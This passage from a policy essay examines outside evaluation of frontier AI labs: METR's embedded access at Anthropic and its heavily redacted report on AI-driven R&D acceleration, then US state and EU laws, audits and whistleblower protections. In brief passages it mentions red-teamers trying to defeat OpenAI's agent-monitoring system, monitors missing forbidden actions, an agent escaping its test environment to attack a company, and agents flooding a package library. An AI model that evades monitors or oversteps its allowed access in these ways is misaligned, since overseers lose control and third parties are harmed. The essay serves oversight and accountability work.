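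On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and evaluators should disclose redactions and the limits of their access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had reportedly wanted strict control. The Reuters article may have led Anthropic to act sooner, but the talks had apparently begun to change before it was published.

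Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

| Arrangement | Does the company approve the report? | What can the company redact? | What can the evaluator say about redactions? |
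|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, spring 2026 | No, but it approves each use of its non-public information | Any non-public information about itself | Whatever METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Anything, since it can refuse approval | Not announced |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Some information, under terms not yet announced in detail | It can challenge them publicly |
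| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No | Information in narrowly defined categories | It can challenge them publicly without revealing what they hide |

Reports differ on what those categories restrict. The longer Reuters story says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. A shorter one, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them as areas where Anthropic can redact what METR writes. Both may be true, but the difference matters because an evaluator that has never seen a passage can report that something was missing but can't judge whether it is important.

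The right to challenge redactions publicly could be useful even though the redacted material stays secret. Suppose Anthropic redacted the share of forbidden actions that its monitoring software misses. METR could write that the company had removed a figure bearing directly on the risk, and that the figure didn't belong to any agreed category of redaction. A journalist or a senator would then know what to ask for. In the earlier model, this right makes it nearly certain that outsiders learn of a broken promise, but not of the finding.

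### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

The first prominent report after the October agreement was about how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models. METR worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. By METR's own account, reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information altogether.

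METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It also found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

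METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR writes that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect.

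This project tested older, weaker terms than those Anthropic announced in October. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that it had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, whereas under the third tier it can remove only information in certain categories.

Because the right to redact was broad, readers got METR's verdict but little of its reasoning. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR does the analysis. Most of the evidence that could have helped readers choose between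 these figures is missing.

Readers can't treat the missing evidence as decisive either, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain what to make of it. Another evaluator might have read the same data differently. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. One reason to trust that judgement is that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

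It's unclear whether the October terms would have released more of the evidence. Their protected categories include model architecture, which some of the redacted evidence may concern. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted an analysis of bottlenecks in this case, and reporters didn't mention a category that would cover it. But the published accounts may not include the whole list, and a company could protect most of this evidence by adding "training methods" to its contract with the next evaluator.

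If METR had not had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, readers would have seen a shorter report and assumed that the index was METR's best evidence.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic described a large speedup from AI but said it was still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the company's overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

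1.97 is less than two, so Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true, but METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press story in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee might have noticed the same gap between the two versions, but would have had no comparable right to tell the public.

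### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

McCandlish responded the day METR published, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said METR had been completely free to reach them. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought Anthropic had made the right decision, because the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

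The safety argument is reasonable, because an exact account of how to double the speed of AI development would help every competitor, including careless ones. But the commercial argument would justify the same redactions even if there were no danger, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety argument mattered. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it more reason to guard its methods.

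It would help to know whether Anthropic would show the evidence to people who can't use it to build a model. Thezvi, who would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having anyway, endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. If Anthropic objects only to competitors seeing the evidence, it should accept a confidential briefing for a congressional committee, provided the committee can keep the evidence secret.

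The finding that Anthropic had made two years of progress in one was awkward for the company because its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. But an investor might welcome that finding, so Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish it isn't strong evidence that the company would tolerate a damaging one. The criticism of the August risk report is better evidence because it had no obvious commercial benefit.

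### What a company can still take back

A contract protects an evaluator's right to publish what it has learned, but the company chooses which evaluators get access. METR depends less on these companies for money than most contractors would. It takes no payment from them for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and its *Updates* report that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of the companies' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

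Anthropic also expects its evaluators to be independent of it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists owning shares in the developer and receiving funding from it as examples of disqualifying ties. It isn't clear how this applies to ordinary fees. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. A consultancy may hope for other work from the same client, even if it charges nothing for the evaluation.

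The need to renew access probably threatens an evaluator's independence more than payment does. Suppose an evaluator expects to write ten more reports about a company and thinks that including one harsh paragraph would create a 20% chance of losing access. Including it would mean two fewer reports on average. An honest evaluator who cares only about informing the public would leave the paragraph out unless it informed the public more than those two reports would. If the contract guaranteed access for three years regardless of what the evaluator wrote, the evaluator would have much less reason to weigh the paragraph against future access. Reuters's account of the METR agreement doesn't mention a fixed term.

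Anthropic's record with METR is encouraging on this point. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the overall argument and a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, partly because the survey's sample was too small. Three months later, Anthropic let METR into the company for the acceleration project, and in October it gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and dropping it after a critical review would have caused an outcry. A little-known firm couldn't count on the same treatment. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

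The approval rule for new firms makes the problem worse. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. SecureBio's report therefore also serves as a test for future access, judged by the company under review. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for caution, especially about biology, where a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But it could address that concern by testing how well a new evaluator handles secrets and deciding, before it sees the findings, whether to grant more access and wider publication rights.

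Some of the precautions that Reuters says were under discussion could also weaken reviews. One was to have company employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked. An observer might stop someone from copying training code, but staff are unlikely to criticise their managers with another employee in the room. Having an observer present also conflicts with METR's request for private interviews. The two sides could compromise by allowing observers when evaluators handle the most valuable code but not during interviews.

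Another proposed precaution would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied only to individuals, a large evaluator could assign different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, an evaluator would have only one company to study, and none if that company ended the contract. It would also be harder to produce a report like the one in May, which drew on evidence from four developers.

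Even an evaluator with good terms may have too few people. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, although a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he still preferred six to none. The more documents a company opens to a team of that size, the more will go unread, so METR might miss an awkward result that nobody had tried to hide.

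OpenAI's arrangements developed more slowly. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR published the results of another exercise there. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other assessors followed on 16 November. By then, evaluators had contracts with both companies that had made pledges in September, but no common standard to enforce.

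### What staff researchers gain from evaluators' rights

Anthropic's agreement gives six people from METR, but not Anthropic's own researchers, a right to publish, so the psychologist who wrote the dependence study would still need her employer's approval.

UA.News reports, however, that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team much as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment. If managers shelved her paper, she could tell METR, which might then report that the company had suppressed a finding of harm. She wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken the law, as she might under a whistleblower statute, or risk breaching her contract by talking to a journalist.

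But METR might reasonably decide that the study was outside its field. Its work at Anthropic has focused on automated research, sabotage and loss of control, and SecureBio's is on biological and chemical weapons. None of Anthropic's announced arrangements is specifically about users' mental health. The ban on customer data would also prevent METR from rerunning an analysis of 20,000 users' conversations. If the researcher's draft contained only totals and averages, METR could still compare it with the company's public statements, much as it compared the two versions of the risk report.

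She would also be taking a risk. Few people would know about the study, so managers could easily guess who had told METR. OpenAI dismissed Korbak even though his job was to talk to METR, and he says this was partly because of how he did it. In their letter, the evaluators demand protection from retaliation, but this would help her only if it also covered staff who speak to evaluators. A company could promise in its contract with METR not to punish employees for answering METR's questions. If the company broke that promise, METR could object on her behalf, and she wouldn't have to fight her employer alone.

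A university psychology department would be a better evaluator for the dependence study. Under the third tier's terms, the company could give it anonymised conversations and any internal drafts on users' well-being that managers had decided not to publish. The department could publish the result without the company's approval, though the researcher who discovered the effect might not be named on the paper.

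## Laws that add outside checks to company commitments

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in. Under a second compromise, companies still write their own safety rules, but a law requires them to publish and follow those rules, and sometimes to let an auditor check that they do. California enacted the first such law in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar ones.

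### Company rules that California can enforce

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers whose models exceed the same computing threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, and it defines catastrophic risk in much the same way. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they use outside assessors. If a company doesn't follow its framework, only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

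A company could use this to make an enforceable promise about research. Suppose its framework stated that safety researchers could publish their risk assessments after a 30-day confidentiality check. If managers shelved an assessment because of its conclusions, the Attorney General could sue. But SB 53 doesn't require such a promise, and no developer appears to have made one. A framework is also by definition about catastrophic risks, so the promise would be hard to extend to the dependence study.

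The company can also drop a commitment later just by publishing an updated policy, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out. It must publish the new version of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. That is better than a policy management can change by internal email, because outsiders will learn of the change and can ask about it. But the company could also write a framework that did almost nothing about the risks in the first place.

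With each new or substantially changed model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The redaction rules are much like the FRONTIER Act's, except that the company doesn't have to send the government an unredacted copy.

The group's main criticism is that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The criticism seems right. If a company ran fewer tests than its framework promised and published an accurate summary of the tests it did run, the Attorney General would have little reason to investigate.

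One provision of SB 53 does make it risky for a company to bury a study. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company shelved the study from the earlier example, which found that its monitoring software misses 12% of forbidden actions, and then announced that the software caught nearly everything, the study would be evidence against it. The company would face less legal risk if it shelved the study and said nothing.

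The duty to report accidents has gaps too. Companies have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", but three of the four kinds require that physical harm has already occurred. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the law will often miss an AI agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company (recommendations for amending SB 53, which appear alongside the institute's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, 2026). Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Since the summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to do, it can limit what the state learns by assessing less. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts the same incentive. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition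 of an incident.

### Auditors in Illinois, California and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats most of SB 53 and adds outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. From 1 January 2028, each large developer has to hire an independent auditor every year. The rules on the auditor's independence and access are much like the FRONTIER Act's, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

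The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the company's framework contained the promise about research, the auditor could ask for a list of finished assessments and check that none had disappeared.

But the company decides what to redact, and the copy of the report it sends to the state is also redacted. Officials can ask for access to the report, but that access is subject to redactions too. METR can publicly challenge a redaction under its October agreement with Anthropic. The Illinois auditor has no such right, and the company can bind it to confidentiality. So although the auditor has a firmer right than METR to enter the company, it has less right to tell the public what it found there.

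As with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, a company with a weak framework could still pass.

California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) is therefore mistaken in describing the two laws as the first in the country to require independent audits.

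Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set standards for "independent verification organizations" and decide how to approve and remove these organizations. They will report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at any company. A developer might pay for an audit because one that met the state's standards would count as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sued the developer over a harm.

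The other law creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before auditing a company's compliance with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or punish their own employees for whistleblowing, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. Auditors give their report to the company they audited, and the legislature's digest of the law mentions no duty to publish it.

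These rules may eventually settle some awkward questions about independence. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The credits let METR run a model from the same family as one that took part. SB 813 lets a verifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, so accepting free computing for the assessment probably wouldn't disqualify it.

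New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as very similar, except for Illinois's audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the version that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final law is closer to California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

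### Europe's reporting duties

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Companies can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories, including OpenAI, send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where that would help manage the risks. The code isn't binding, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it. The code's examples of a healthy safety culture include giving risk staff enough independence to assess risks without bias. This comes closer to research independence than anything the three American states ask for, but it doesn't cover whether staff can publish.

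The European definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health. If the chatbot harmed lonely users badly enough, the company might have to report it to the AI Office, though it wouldn't have to under SB 53. But the definition fits AI models poorly, because legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and then applied it to the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation.

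| Law | What the company must publish | What it may redact | Who checks | Which staff the law protects | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments for each model | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Attorney General, without routine inspections | Those who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
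| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Verifiers may redact their own yearly reports | A state agency, which checks the auditors | Auditors' employees | Removal from the state's list; referral to the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; standards due by 2028, registry by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | As SB 53 | Yearly private auditor; Attorney General | As SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
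| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | New state office; Attorney General | Employees in general, under older state law | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Summaries, under the code | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | AI Office | People who report breaches of the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

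Under the earlier model, the American fines are far too small to stop a company from hiding a finding that would cost it a lot of money. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

### A protected report and an unprotected paper

None of these laws gives an employed researcher a right to publish. SB 53 begins with a finding that the public would benefit from more information as companies conduct "internal research on their technologies' impacts", but this finding does not impose a legal duty on companies.

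SB 53 bars companies from silencing or punishing certain employees for giving information "to the Attorney General, a federal authority", their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Illinois uses almost the same words and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients.

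Suppose a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon. Under SB 53, she can send her draft paper to the Attorney General, and the company can't lawfully dismiss her for it. If she sends the same draft to a journal, SB 53 doesn't protect her, and the company can dismiss her and sue her for breaching confidentiality. The Attorney General may pass her report to the governor, legislators or other agencies, but journalists can't obtain it through a public records request. From 2027, the public will get a yearly summary of such reports without names or details.

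Outside evaluators aren't on the lists either, so neither law expressly protects an employee who takes a concern to METR. More surprisingly, the Illinois list omits the auditor that the law requires the company to hire. An employee who tells the auditor that the company skipped its safety tests would have a weaker claim to protection than one who tells the Attorney General. After OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, staff might reasonably want this protection in writing. Illinois could fix this by adding auditors to its list.

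An employee also has to prove why she lost her job. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

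California makes this easier. If an employee shows that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her legal fees and ask a court for temporary protection during the case. But this rule probably wouldn't have helped the OpenAI executive, because a danger to children from an ordinary product isn't a catastrophic risk.

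Illinois offers much less. SB 315 states that it creates no private right to sue, and retaliation isn't among the violations that carry a fine. An employee would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

Neither state's special protections cover the psychologist who wrote the dependence study, since her job isn't to manage critical safety incidents and emotional dependence isn't a catastrophe under either state's definition. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee, but she would have to report a violation of law, and the chatbot may be legal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the 13 current and former employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter complained of this gap. New York's general law also protects a report to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health, even if the employer has broken no law. That law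 could plausibly protect a psychologist in New York who took her study to a health agency, but it wouldn't protect her for sending it to a journal.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to take appropriate action, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public sooner if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. In either case, the information must concern a breach of EU law, so the directive doesn't protect a scientist for publishing a result that is merely unwelcome.

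The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend whistleblower protection to current and former employees and contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, so it could protect people who report some conduct that is now legal. Legal 500 cites chatbots that encourage users' delusions as a reason to pass it.

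### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms resemble those of the Illinois law, but it applies nationally and was signed more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due. However, the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can fine a company for abandoning it. Any company could withdraw without the other signatories' consent, although the attention this would attract would discourage it from doing so.

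The federal government has also tried to restrain the states. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump's December 2025 executive order prepared for lawsuits against state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. Politicians in both parties objected, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that "an executive order can't block states". The order evidently didn't stop Illinois or California from passing new laws in 2026.

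Congress could override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced two outside audits a year and fines of up to $1 million a day. Their FRONTIER Act would also displace state laws, but with yearly audits. Either bill would replace the Illinois audit with a federal one that carries a stronger penalty. A bill that displaced state laws and required only transparency would leave the country with fewer checks than Illinois has now.

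Illinois tried to prepare for federal preemption by letting companies follow federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but only if those rules also come with independent audits. That clause would have no effect if Congress expressly overrode the whole law. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Lawfare essay proposed a similar regulator.

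### Which mixed proposals have serious support

| Proposal | Enacted? | Votes (Senate, then lower house) | Company support | Researcher support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules that the state enforces | California, New York, Illinois | California 29–8, 45–7; Illinois 52–5, 110–0 | Anthropic in California, OpenAI in Illinois | OpenAI staff say they pushed the company towards working with legislators |
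| Mandatory audit | Illinois | 52–5, 110–0 | OpenAI | As above |
| Optional audit by an approved verifier | California | 37–0, 67–6 | Anthropic and OpenAI | As above |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois, for some staff; federal bill pending | Part of the state votes above | Through support for those state laws | Signatories of the 2024 letter asked companies for protection from retaliation |
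| Evaluator access by contract | Not a law | None | Anthropic and OpenAI have signed contracts | More than 200 signed the evaluators' letter |
| Right of company staff to publish | No | None | None known | No organised campaign |

Company-written rules that the state can enforce have gone furthest, with laws in three states that together account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, by the lawmakers' estimate in Dougherty (2026). They met some opposition at first. More than a fifth of the senators who voted on California's SB 53 in 2025 opposed it, according to the vote counts in Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, criticised it heavily, according to *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law*, a copy of an NBC News report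 on nbcnews2026.pages.dev. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Jack Clark praised it for requiring transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates".

Audit bills won much larger majorities a year later. The 37 to 0 vote for SB 813 is weak evidence of support, because the bill cost developers nothing, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records only six votes against it in the Assembly. The Illinois vote is stronger evidence. AnIntent (2026), citing NBC News, reports that the state's House passed a compulsory audit by 110 votes to 0. But no company has yet undergone one, and legislators' support may weaken if the first reports are expensive or mostly redacted.

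Companies' endorsements show that they expect these laws to be tolerable, but not that the laws will make them publish anything awkward. Curi reports that companies that expect regulation anyway try to shape it in their favour, and OpenAI backed California's audit bill only "at the 11th hour". But even late support from a large developer makes it harder for the rest of the industry to claim that audits are unworkable.

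Whistleblower protection has support from both parties in Congress, but the federal bill has not become law after about a year and a half. Contracts with evaluators have the clearest backing from researchers, who would do the evaluations and have written down what they need. Two leading companies have accepted part of what they asked for. But the contracts cover only the few companies that sign them, while a state law applies to every developer above its threshold.

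The publication right has the least support. The closest proposal, in the 2024 letter, was a voluntary commitment by companies to let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Every other proposal in the table lets the company decide whether its employee's paper is published. This is probably part of why companies are comfortable with those proposals, and it may be why the publication right has no sponsor.

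A smaller change might attract more support. SB 53 lists ten subjects that every framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. California could add a requirement to explain how the company decides whether its risk researchers may publish. Each company would still write its own rule, possibly a poor one. But it would have to publish the rule, so job candidates could read it, and the Attorney General could enforce it.
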